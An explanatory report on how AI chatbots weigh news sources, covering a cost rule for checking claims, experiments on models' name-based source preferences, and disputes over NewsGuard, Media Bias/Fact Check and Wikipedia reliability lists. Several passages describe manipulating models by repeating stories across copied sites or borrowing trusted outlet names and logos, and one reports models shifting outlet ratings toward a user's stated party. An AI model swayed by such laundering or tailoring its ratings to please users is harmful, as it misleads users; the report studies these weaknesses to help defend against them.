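Checking takes time and computing power, and many claims don't justify it. A simple rule is to check a claim when:

chance the claim is false × loss if believed × chance the check catches it > cost of checking

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. Both sides need the same unit, such as money or minutes of the user's time. Suppose a claim has a 0.3 chance of being false, wrongly believing it would mean a loss of 10 units for the user, and a check would catch the error 80% of the time. The left side is then 0.3 × 10 × 0.8, or 2.4, so a check that takes 1 unit is worth making. With the same loss, catch rate and check, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the claim is false is above 0.125.

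Ownership, track record and network evidence all help to estimate how likely a claim is to be true. Suppose half of all claims of a certain kind are true, and an outlet's reports on the subject have proved right 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 2.33. The table keeps the loss at 10 and the catch rate at 0.8.

| What the signals show | Chance the claim is false | Average loss prevented | Check at a cost of 1? |
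|---|---|---|---|
| One report from the outlet | 0.30 | 2.4 | Yes |
| One report that flatters the outlet's government owner (ratio 1.125) | 0.47 | 3.8 | Yes |
| Two independent outlets with the same record | 0.16 | 1.2 | Yes, barely |
| Three independent outlets with the same record | 0.07 | 0.6 | No |
| One report and a hundred copies of it | 0.30 | 2.4 | Yes |

A mistake would do the most damage in the case in the last row. A system that counted the hundred copies as independent reports would skip the check, so propagandists who copied a story across many sites would both mislead the system and prevent it from discovering the error.

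A system also shouldn't count the same evidence twice. If auditors have scored a broadcaster separately on claims about its government, that score already reflects the owner's influence, so lowering it again because of the ownership label would exaggerate the doubt.

The loss depends on the user as well as the claim. Someone who is just curious whether the flood cut the railway loses little by believing a false report, but someone about to travel to the coast might lose a day. A chatbot that knows why a user is asking can better choose which claims to check. The rule also assumes that the chatbot would otherwise pass the claim on as true. If it already doubts a story and would say so, a check prevents less harm, though it may still give the user a better answer.

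False alarms, where the check rejects a true claim, complicate the rule. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports an experiment in which a language model identified 90% of false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly marked them as false. The rule can allow for this by adding the expected loss from false alarms to the cost of checking: the chance that the claim is true, times the chance that the check wrongly rejects it, times the loss from rejecting a true claim. If that loss is also 10 and the check rejects 5% of true claims, this adds 0.7 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.35, and the check in the first example is still worthwhile. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, it adds 1.4, and the check only breaks even.

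The catch rate determines when a system should fall back on the source. On the day the dam collapses, nobody has published an inspection report or a reliable count of the missing, so a check might catch a false claim only 10% of the time. The average loss prevented is then 0.3 × 10 × 0.1, or 0.3, which is less than the effort of 1 that a search takes. Skipping the search doesn't make the claim more believable. The chatbot should report that the state broadcaster has announced a timely evacuation, add that the government owns the broadcaster and that no independent source has confirmed the story, and give the claim little weight. If satellite images and hospital records raise the catch rate to 0.8 a week later, the same check prevents an average loss of 2.4, so a system that stored its first answer should check again before repeating it.

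## How language models already weigh sources by name

Developers have to add ownership labels, track records and claim checks to a chatbot, but even without them a language model treats sources differently, because its training has given it associations with names such as the BBC and Amazon. A model has a source preference if it favours information because of the name attached to it, when the content is the same. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, most models favoured institutions over individuals and some well-known brands over others. Repeating a claim or changing the name on it often changed which source a model favoured.

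### Conflicting facts from invented sources

To separate source preference from what the models might already know, Schuster and colleagues used 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities. They changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or a company's headquarters, to create 7,440 pairs of equally plausible but contradictory records. They also invented the sources, which were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505.

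Each of the 13 openly downloadable models saw two records and had to choose between two answers to a question about them. The researchers read off the probability the model gave each answer, first without sources and then with them:

source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

Suppose two records give different nationalities for a fictional woman, and a model gives one nationality a 55% probability when neither record has a source. If that probability rises to 75% when its record carries a civil registry's name and the other carries a username, the model's preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes any preference the model had for that nationality for other reasons. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour a particular position.

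All 13 models favoured a record with a source over one marked as having none. Government agencies ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers, and private individuals and social media users ranked lowest. Eleven of the models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. An individual's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

Forcing a model to choose may create preferences that it would not show if it could decline to answer, so the researchers repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". Seven models gave this option a probability below 3% even when the records had no sources and nothing in them could settle the question. Eleven of the 13 models still ranked the four types of source in the same order. The test didn't cover free-form answers or step-by-step reasoning, which chatbots normally use.

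### Repeating a claim

Repetition reversed the ranking. Schuster and colleagues gave each model one record from a government agency and two identical copies of a contradictory record from social media. When two different users had posted the copies, preference shifted towards the social media record by 34 points on average, and every model favoured it. When one user had posted both copies, the shift was still 30 points. But when the record appeared once, under both users' names, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government record.

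This is almost the opposite of Goldman's rule for dependent sources, because the models responded strongly to the repeated text and only weakly to the second name.

An instruction not to let simple repetition influence the choice helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers then retrained one of the smallest models, Gemma-3-4B, using a frozen copy of it as a teacher. The training minimised this quantity:

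loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student if repeating a record moves its answer away from the one the teacher gave without repetition.

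The researchers trained the model on newspapers and private individuals, then tested it on governments and social media users, with a prompt to consider the sources' credibility. Before training, the model favoured a government record over an unsourced one by 29.6 points, but repeating the unsourced record shifted this by 45.9 points, enough to reverse the preference. After training, the model favoured the government record by 21.5 points and repetition shifted this by 9.55, leaving a lead of about 12 points. Training therefore reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, and by 78.3% when the government record was compared with one from social media.

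Exact copies are easy to handle, as Schuster and colleagues acknowledge, because software could delete them before they reach the model. The Pravda network's translated stories would be harder to detect, and nobody has tested the retrained model on reworded or translated copies.

Some newer models are less swayed by repetition if the text explains where each report came from. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios with conflicting reports. Qwen3.5-27B's choices changed by only 2 percentage points when a report was repeated, by 6 when a second messenger relayed the same observation, and by 59 when that messenger reported a separate observation. A separate observation changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. But propagandists, like the attacker in Chen and colleagues' test, don't disclose that their reports share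 an origin.

### The same story under different names

Invented sources show which types of source a model favours, but real outlets also have reputations. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, had a language model write pairs of equivalent articles on the same news event. They put a different outlet's name on each article and asked 12 models which one they would publish, based on journalistic standards. They then varied the names and counted how often each outlet's article was chosen. A model that judged only the text would have chosen every outlet about half the time.

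Larger models, such as GPT-4.1-Mini and Phi-4, clearly preferred some outlets to others, and their rankings mostly agreed. The smallest models had weak preferences. Two models built from the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, but then trained differently, ranked outlets quite differently, so the preferences don't come only from the web text the base model was trained on.

Khan and colleagues then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same news. Showing the outlets' names substantially changed which articles most of the models chose. When the researchers swapped the names, the models' choices tended to follow the names, so they often picked right-leaning outlets' articles when these carried left-leaning or centrist outlets' names. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes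 strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in citations in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*. Five models answered 1,340 questions about the news of 2024, using one left-leaning and one right-leaning article for each. The left-leaning share of citations exceeded the right-leaning share by 5 to 11 percentage points across the models. The skew was consistent but modest, since a gap of 11 points means that about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning article. Six conventional retrieval methods, which rank pages by how well they match the question, ranged from a gap of about 3 points in favor of right-leaning articles to about 2 points in favor of left-leaning ones.

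Removing the outlets' names greatly reduced the skew, and swapping them almost completely reversed it. GPT-4o correctly identified an article's political leaning from its text only 64% of the time, but from the outlet's name almost every time. Two instructions to avoid bias made the skew worse in nearly every case.

Neither study shows that the models favour a political side as such, because neither matched the left-leaning and right-leaning outlets on accuracy. The models may instead favour outlets they associate with accuracy. Dai and colleagues advise against simply hiding names, because names also help a system distinguish reputable outlets from unknown ones.

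Both news experiments used English text and mainly American political categories. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) reports that when documents in different languages contradict each other, models also favour the one in the language of the question. Someone who asks about the war in Ukraine in Russian could therefore get an answer that leans towards Russian-language pages, regardless of how the model rates the outlets.

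### What agents choose in live searches

These experiments gave models two or three articles to choose from, but a chatbot searching the web sees many more. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected from 613 users, DeepSeek cited 34% of the links its searches returned, Claude 20% and Grok 2%. About 5% or fewer of the cited links came from the model's memory instead of the search, and these led to especially popular sites. But popular sites may have better pages, so these records can't be used to separate the effect of a site's name from that of its content.

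Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, separated the effect of a source's name from the effect of its content, but for shopping, hotels and academic papers, not news. Twelve agents (models that search and choose on a user's behalf) handled 4,822 requests with live web results. A separate model, which couldn't see the sites' names, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers rotated every list so that each result appeared in every position, then compared results that met the same requirements.

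All 12 agents favoured some sites and avoided others. For example, all of them favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

The researchers also looked at pairs in which one result met one more requirement than the other, and counted the cases in which the agent chose exactly one of the two. The agent chose the worse result 68% of the time when that result came from a site it favoured and the better one came from a site it avoided. When the sites were swapped, it chose the worse result 2% of the time. When it neither favoured nor avoided either site, the figure was 19%.

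Hiding the web addresses and site names weakened the preferences. Restoring the address alone recovered more than 80% of the lost effect in nine of the 11 models. When the researchers swapped the addresses and names on two results and left the rest of the text unchanged, the agents chose a result more often when it carried the favoured site's name. The increase ranged from 2.5 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of search.

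Training can create such a preference even when nobody intends it. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products, always rewarding the choice that better met the request. They attached the name of an invented shop to the better product in 80% of the pairs. The models then chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the two products were equally suitable. When the name was on the better product in half the pairs, the figure stayed at about 50%. This balanced training also removed an existing preference for Amazon. A model could learn to favour a news outlet in the same way if the outlet's articles usually accompanied the answers the trainers rewarded.

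Missing information also strengthened the preference. When a page didn't give a price, agents sometimes justified choosing a favoured shop by assuming it was cheap. Adding the same price to both products made all five models tested choose the favoured shop less often, by 3 to 28 points.

The problem appears to persist in newer models. Schuster's and Khan's models were mostly small and are now old, but Song's agents included GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and within the Qwen and Llama families the newer models had stronger preferences than the older ones.

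### What models answer about sources and what they do

Asking a model which source is more credible is an unreliable way to predict which one it will favour in practice. Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models directly about 15 contrasts between sources and compared the answers with the models' earlier choices. In 139 of the 195 comparisons, the stated preference went in the same direction as the earlier one but was stronger. In 38, the model had a clear preference when choosing between records and the opposite preference when asked. Khan and colleagues also found mismatches. GPT-4.1-Mini favoured accounts with fewer followers when asked directly but gave more weight to larger followings when it chose between articles.

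Zhang and colleagues measured the gap more directly, using track records. In their scenarios, two sources disagreed over which of two answers was right. One had been right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which answer it would choose. They then swapped the records and measured how much the choices changed.

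| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

Zhang and colleagues didn't count either answer as correct, but Bayes' theorem gives a benchmark. With two possible answers, a source that is right half the time adds no evidence. If the two answers start out equally likely, the better source's answer has a 7/8 chance of being right. A model that always picked the likelier answer would therefore switch its choice every time the sources' records were swapped, as GPT-6 Sol did. Qwen3.8-27B could identify the better source almost perfectly but didn't use that information when choosing an answer.

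Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, found a similar failure with real news outlets. They asked 13 models, none newer than GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They told each model that a named outlet had given a figure, often a wrong one, and measured how far the model's answer moved. When only the outlet differed, answers moved further for the more reliable one in just 51% or 52% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. An outlet's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were tiny. Larger and newer models did no better at weighing reliability.

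The problem was partly that the models misjudged some outlets, since their ratings only moderately matched those of experts. But they also didn't fully use their own ratings. When a prompt made them rate the outlet before answering, the correlation between their ratings and how far their answers moved was only 0.46.

These results seem to clash with the strong preferences that Khan and colleagues found. The most likely reason is that Khan's models compared two named outlets side by side, while Ashkinaze's models had to decide how much one outlet should change an answer they had already given. Chatbots do both tasks, and a test of one doesn't predict how they will do on the other.

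A preference can also appear in a model's ratings but not in its actions. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated a proposed answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when told that they had written it. Yet they corrected every wrong answer in the comparison, whether the prompt credited it to them or to another assistant. An audit that relied on ratings would have found a bias that did not affect the corrections.

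Instructions can narrow the gap, depending on their wording. Telling models to ignore the source failed in Khan's and Dai's experiments. In Song's tests, telling agents that a shop's address had nothing to do with its prices had almost no effect, but telling them that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap reduced the preference in all five models.

Telling a model how to use a source's record seems to work better than telling it to be fair. Zhang and colleagues got larger changes by giving models a rule for using the evidence. In Qwen3.5-27B, swapping the sources' records changed choices by 1 point at first, by 26 when the prompt restated the relevant facts, and by 64 when it organised them and added a rule for weighing them. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B barely responded. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that automatically optimised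 prompts reduced the influence of outlets' names.

### Borrowed names

A model that weighs sources by name also gives weight to false names. Khan and colleagues found that many models treat an outlet's brand name, web address and social media handle similarly, as long as they look alike. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it saw the full name, but only 53% when it saw the X handle @apfactcheck. The outlet lost almost all its advantage because the handle doesn't resemble the full name. An impostor whose handle contains the full name might gain that advantage, though Khan and colleagues didn't test fake handles.

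In Song's swap experiment, the same text did better under a favoured site's name in every test, which suggests what an impostor could gain. Dai and colleagues warn that a right-leaning publisher could get more citations by using a left-leaning outlet's name. The risk extends to images. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of models that process pictures and text, found that they associate credibility with particular news brands. It warns that someone could exploit this to launder or suppress content. For example, a forger could suppress a true story by putting a distrusted outlet's logo on it.

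Ordinary software can check a page's web address against a table of verified outlets, so the model doesn't have to guess whose page it is reading. This check would have exposed CourrierFrance24.fr. The same table could link @apfactcheck to the Associated Press and restore the credit that the real account loses.

### When a preference for a source is reasonable

Preferring one source over another can be reasonable. In Schuster's experiment the two records were equally plausible, so only the source could favour one over the other. A civil registry is more likely than an anonymous user to know someone's date of birth. A preference is reasonable if the name changes the likelihood ratio by about as much as the source's track record on that subject justifies.

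Khan and colleagues found that models adjust their preferences for sources to the subject. They gave models two paraphrases of the same research paper, each labeled with a different journal or conference, and asked which belonged on a university reading list. The models chose the version labeled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health or medicine, but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. This is sensible, because a medical journal's reviewers are better at judging clinical trials than image-recognition software. The models also chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% of the time for groceries.

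The adjustment was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because most cover many subjects, and it didn't always make sense. For papers on computational linguistics, the models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist workshop on machine translation. They also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its founding year or the number of years since. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), which compares spiritual and scientific statements, reports that the effect of a source label can even reverse depending on the statement's content. A single ranking of a model's source preferences would not show these variations.

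The models' preference for government sources needs the same adjustment. It runs opposite to a state-affiliation label, which marks government ties as a reason for caution. The two needn't conflict, since a registry recording a birth has little reason to lie, while a ministry describing its own conduct may have a strong one. But the fictional facts in Schuster's experiment gave the agencies no stake in the answer, so the experiment can't show whether the models would trust a ministry less when its reputation depended on the claim.

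Schuster and colleagues take no position on how models should rank sources. They point out that powerful interests can capture institutions, and that individuals from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, whereas the models usually rank newspapers above individuals.

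After the dam collapse, the models would by default rank the ministry's statement about the evacuation first and the villagers' posts about the flood last. A developer could test for this by asking a model about the flooded railway and then about the evacuation, giving it the same two sources each time. If the model gives the ministry as much weight on the evacuation as on the railway, its weighting does not account for the ministry's interest in the answer.

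## Disputed reliability lists and how AI systems take them over

A developer who finds that a model trusts a ministry too much about the ministry's own conduct needs a standard for correcting it. Organisations that rate news outlets already offer one, and copying their lists takes far less work than checking thousands of outlets. The best-known lists in English come from NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and Wikipedia's volunteer editors. All three depend on human judgement, and politicians in Washington have attacked NewsGuard's and Wikipedia's as biased against conservatives. AI systems have still absorbed parts of these lists, either because a company paid for them or because a model's training data included text about them.

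### Who compiles the lists, and how

NewsGuard employs journalists to score websites from 0 to 100. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine criteria, and a site gets either all or none of the points for each one.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
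| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 |
| Names the people who produce the content | 5 |

NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60, and advises "maximum caution" below 40. It accepts that all-or-nothing marking makes some scores less precise, but considers partial credit unworkable across thousands of sites. As a result, a site that narrowly fails the most heavily weighted criterion loses the same 22 points as one that publishes almost only hoaxes.

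A NewsGuard analyst drafts each rating and contacts the publisher if the site seems likely to fail any criterion. At least one senior editor and both co-chief executives then review the draft. NewsGuard prints the publisher's comments in a written explanation called a "Nutrition Label" and publishes complaints on its website. Publishers can therefore reply, but NewsGuard decides whether to change the score.

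State ownership can affect NewsGuard's score. A government-owned outlet that accurately quotes its owner's false claims without questioning them may fail the 22-point criterion, especially if it has no effective charter protecting its independence. An AI system that combined the score with a state-affiliation label could therefore count the same evidence twice.

Media Bias/Fact Check rates each outlet separately for political bias, from extreme left to extreme right, and for factual reporting, from very low to very high. It also gives each outlet a credibility rating of high, medium or low. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) report in *Decoding AI Judgment* that the credibility rating combines factual accuracy, bias, and traffic or longevity. A careful new site with few readers could therefore rate lower than its accuracy deserves.

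Wikipedia's list covers sources whose reliability its editors have debated repeatedly. Editors raise a source on a public noticeboard and can open a formal request for comment. An editor who took no part in the discussion then sums up the result, weighing the arguments rather than just counting votes. The main categories are generally reliable, no consensus (or additional considerations apply), generally unreliable, and deprecated. Editors should normally avoid citing a deprecated source, except in cases such as describing what the outlet has said about itself.

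Wikipedia's editors can also split an entry by subject or period. They treat Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science but not on other subjects. In 2021 they narrowly decided against deprecating China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, partly because some Chinese topics have few other usable sources. They allow it as a source for the Chinese government's position and, with care, for non-political events in China. They also warn that when China Daily omits a detail, that is no evidence the detail is untrue. Of the three lists, Wikipedia's comes closest to the separate likelihood ratios that the state broadcaster needed in the dam example.

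### Routes into AI systems

The simplest way for a model to take over these lists is to learn them from its training data, which requires no decision by a developer. This can happen because Wikipedia's list and many of Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings are public, and other websites discuss them. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, found direct signs of this. They asked three openly downloadable models to rate news outlets and give short reasons. In the answers from OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, Media Bias/Fact Check appeared 88 times and AllSides, which rates political bias, 45 times. NewsGuard appeared six times in the answers from Llama 3.3. Only a small share of the models' answers cited these raters, but a model can use what it has learned without naming the source.

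NewsGuard has also tried to sell its ratings for training AI models. In February 2023 it encouraged AI companies to use them in supervised learning, where developers train a model on examples of good answers, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*. NewsGuard does not disclose its clients. Anthropic and Microsoft told the Free Beacon that they do not train models on NewsGuard's data, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not respond.

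AI companies license some of NewsGuard's data. On its website, NewsGuard lists top AI companies and search engines among its users. Its chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, told the Free Beacon that the AI industry had used its data only through FAILSafe, the feed described earlier, which he said focuses on Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. "AI companies do not license our data about domestic news sites," he wrote. If he is right, AI companies had not licensed the ratings at the center of the fiercest American argument about NewsGuard.

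Developers could also use a list to remove low-rated outlets from training data or rank them lower in search results. Outsiders would struggle to detect either, and the public evidence does not show that any large developer does either with these three lists. System instructions, which a company gives its chatbot to follow in every conversation, are a little better documented. Yang and Menczer (2023, revised February 2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, cite leaked instructions that seem to tell chatbots to consider the quality and credibility of sources when searching. The companies have not confirmed these instructions, and it is unclear how a model decides which sources are credible.

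Developers' published rules leave the same gap. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour, instructed models to describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support, without giving fringe views undue prominence. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for scepticism towards content from low-quality or unreliable websites. Neither document names a list or defines reliability by criteria like NewsGuard's, so models have to rely largely on what they learned in training.

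NewsGuard's own chatbot relies openly on the company's reliability ratings. When NewsGuard (2026) launched NewsGuard AI in June, it announced that the chatbot would answer only from about 12,000 sources it rates as generally reliable, out of more than 36,000 it has rated. The approved sources include opinion sites from across the political spectrum, local governments and hospitals. The chatbot also draws on a catalogue of 64,000 instances of false claims. Users can look up the ratings, and those who distrust them at least know that NewsGuard uses them to choose the chatbot's sources.

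The design creates a conflict of interest. NewsGuard shares revenue equally with the publishers that its chatbot cites, and only publishers it rates as reliable can earn this money. NewsGuard also has a reason to keep its marketing partners among the eligible outlets. This makes outside checks on the ratings more important, though it doesn't show that any rating is wrong.

### How closely models reproduce expert ratings

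Yang and Menczer tested how models rate news outlets without being given a reliability list. They gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for a credibility score between 0 and 1, or −1 if the model had no information about the site. They compared the scores with the merged expert ratings that Lin and colleagues had compiled.

On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.50 with the experts' ratings. The models agreed with one another much more closely, at 0.79. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models summarise similar descriptions of outlets from overlapping training data.

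This agreement means that asking several models adds little evidence. With the expert ratings as a rough standard, the correlation between two models after controlling for the experts is (0.79 − 0.50²) / (1 − 0.50²), or 0.72. The formula for correlated sources then gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.72), so nine models are worth about 1.3 independent raters. This is approximate, because experts also make mistakes and the correlations compare rankings, not scores.

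Within each company's family of models, larger models refused to rate sites more often, and smaller models made more errors. The researchers checked a sample of 200 sites by hand and found that some models had rated sites they failed to identify. Five of the nine models confused aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, with the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose address is aldf.org. A refusal is more useful than a rating based on the wrong organization, because a system can look the site up after a refusal.

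The researchers also measured political bias by subtracting the experts' score from the model's and comparing the result for left-leaning and right-leaning sites. By default, seven of the nine models significantly favoured left-leaning sites compared with the experts. Telling the models they were Republicans tilted all nine towards right-leaning sites, and telling them they were Democrats tilted eight towards left-leaning ones. Ratings were usually closer to the experts' when the models were given an Independent identity than by default. A chatbot that adapts to its user's politics might therefore give two users different ratings of the same newspaper.

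Loru and colleagues report the same experiment as *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, whose comparison with NewsGuard appeared earlier. They gave three models the text of 2,302 English-language homepages, not just the addresses. Of the outlets that NewsGuard rated reliable, GPT-4o mini classed 33% as unreliable. All three models made this mistake substantially more often with right-leaning sites.

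The models agreed with Media Bias/Fact Check on more than 90% of outlets with high or low credibility. But GPT-4o mini classed 75% of medium-credibility outlets as unreliable and Llama 3.1 classed 66% as unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them almost evenly. The words the models picked out as decisive on unreliable sites included "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state". Some of these terms appear on conspiracy sites, but a model that reacts to political vocabulary will also penalise careful outlets that cover politics.

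*Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* (Prama and Islam, 2025) compares nine models' ratings of the country's 20 most popular outlets with those of local journalism experts. The average correlation was 0.72 between models and 0.45 between models and experts. Most models gave higher ratings to outlets that favoured one party, the Awami League. With only 20 outlets, a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to about 0.74, so the study can't show that models do worse in Bangladesh than elsewhere. It does suggest that they can show a party preference when rating outlets in a country whose politics their developers may know little about.

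Wenzel Neves and colleagues found much closer agreement with experts. They asked their three models about 27 American and 20 German outlets and compared the answers with Media Bias/Fact Check. The correlations for credibility were 0.80 to 0.84 for the American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for the German ones. These outlets were well known enough to appear in public opinion surveys, which may explain much of the difference from Yang and Menczer's 0.50.

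The models' credibility ratings agreed far less with the public's. For the American outlets, they had correlations of 0.36 to 0.44 with Democrats' ratings and −0.24 to −0.01 with Republicans'. Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings were also much closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may look left-leaning partly because they follow the experts, but this does not establish whether the experts are right.

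### The China Daily complaint

The best-known complaint against NewsGuard is that it scores China Daily at 44.5 and Newsmax, a conservative American outlet, at 20. The Free Beacon reported these and similar scores, such as 17.5 for The Federalist. Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, made a similar criticism in a 2024 letter to technology companies.

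Most of the gap comes from the 22-point criterion on false content, which China Daily passed and Newsmax failed. Without those points China Daily would score 22.5, almost the same as Newsmax. NewsGuard must also have failed China Daily on responsible reporting, because that criterion is worth 18 points and no combination of criteria that includes it adds up to China Daily's score of 44.5.

Skibinski answered that China Daily had published misleading claims but too few clearly false ones to fail the top criterion, while Newsmax had published enough to fail it. He accused the Free Beacon of cherry-picking, since Fox News and the *New York Post* score well above China Daily. Fox News also scores 20 points higher than its left-leaning rival MSNBC. NewsGuard tells readers to treat China Daily with caution and warns that it "generally fails to maintain basic standards of accuracy".

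Critics reply that phrases such as "important topics" and "significant level" leave room for bias. The Free Beacon found that 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers had given money to Democrats between 2015 and 2022, and six had given to Republicans. It also cites studies in which left-leaning outlets score higher on average. Neither fact proves bias in the ratings, because the two groups of outlets may differ in average accuracy. NewsGuard's criteria reward editorial practices and transparency, and a researcher behind the study that Complexity Science Hub publicised attributes lower scores partly to smaller partisan sites' lack of both. The Free Beacon is also an interested party, since NewsGuard rates it at 80 and the two have argued over its label.

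Skibinski's most important concession was that China's control of information may hide some of China Daily's falsehoods, because NewsGuard counts a claim as false only when there is clear evidence against it. He prefers this rule to guessing, and it is reasonable for a fact-checker, but it favors outlets in countries where the government can suppress the evidence. The two scores are therefore weak evidence of political bias and much stronger evidence that a low rate of proven falsehoods doesn't measure reliability on every subject. For example, a chatbot should give almost no weight to a China Daily denial of abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang, whatever Newsmax scores.

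Gene Hamilton, the president of the conservative group America First Legal, thinks it would be better not to rate Chinese outlets at all. But a chatbot that finds a China Daily page still needs some estimate of its reliability. The ranking's effect depends on how the chatbot uses it. A system that accepts only outlets scoring above 60 excludes both China Daily and Newsmax, but one that weights each page by its outlet's score would give China Daily more than twice the weight of Newsmax, even on pages about Xinjiang.

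### The Federal Trade Commission and NewsGuard

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, became involved because advertisers use NewsGuard's ratings to decide where to buy space. In May 2025 the FTC demanded documents from NewsGuard. NewsGuard (2026) said in a court complaint that the demand covered everything the company had created or received since 2018, including reporters' notes and subscriber lists.

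In September 2025 the FTC (2025) approved a settlement that let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic. The FTC accused advertising agencies of coordinating their decisions about which sites to avoid. The settlement bars Omnicom from denying advertising to publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoint, unless an individual client expressly asks for it. NewsGuard says this effectively stops Omnicom from using its ratings.

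NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the government was punishing it for its opinions. The FTC denied retaliating and refused to cancel its demand for documents. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the FTC withdrew the demand and closed the investigation in April, after three other ad agencies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, agreed not to collude in using ratings firms to control their ad buying.

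The Omnicom condition remains in dispute. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, a judge refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and a federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 6 October 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the FTC had caused. No report of a ruling had appeared by early December.

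Complaints about NewsGuard have also come from the left. Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low rating, sued, arguing that NewsGuard was acting for the US government. According to NewsGuard, a federal judge dismissed the case in March 2025, finding that the site had not adequately alleged government control and that the disputed statements were opinions. The ruling protects NewsGuard's right to publish ratings, and it also gives developers a reason not to store a score as a measured fact.

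### Wikipedia's critics

Wikipedia's list has faced a similar charge. In October 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, about what he saw as left-wing bias, including in how editors rate sources. Larry Sanger, who helped found Wikipedia and later became a critic of it, has called for an end to source blacklists. The critics point out that editors accept most large mainstream news organisations but rate many prominent conservative outlets as unreliable, and that they deprecated Newsmax in 2020. A small group of committed editors can also dominate a discussion, and readers cannot easily tell how representative that group is.

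Defenders of the list reply that Wikipedia's policy doesn't require a source to be neutral, only to have a reputation for checking facts. They can also point to left-wing sites with poor ratings, such as Occupy Democrats, which editors deprecated, and Daily Kos. Anyone can read the debates behind a rating, and editors can reopen a question when an outlet changes. This openness is a good answer to the charge of secrecy but a weaker answer to the charge of bias, because a public debate among people with similar views can still reach a one-sided result.

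The list could influence AI systems even if no model had ever read it. Editors use it when they choose references, so it affects which outlets' reporting gets into Wikipedia articles, and models learn from those articles. A model could therefore absorb the editors' judgements without any sign that they are disputed.

### Six risks of copying a list

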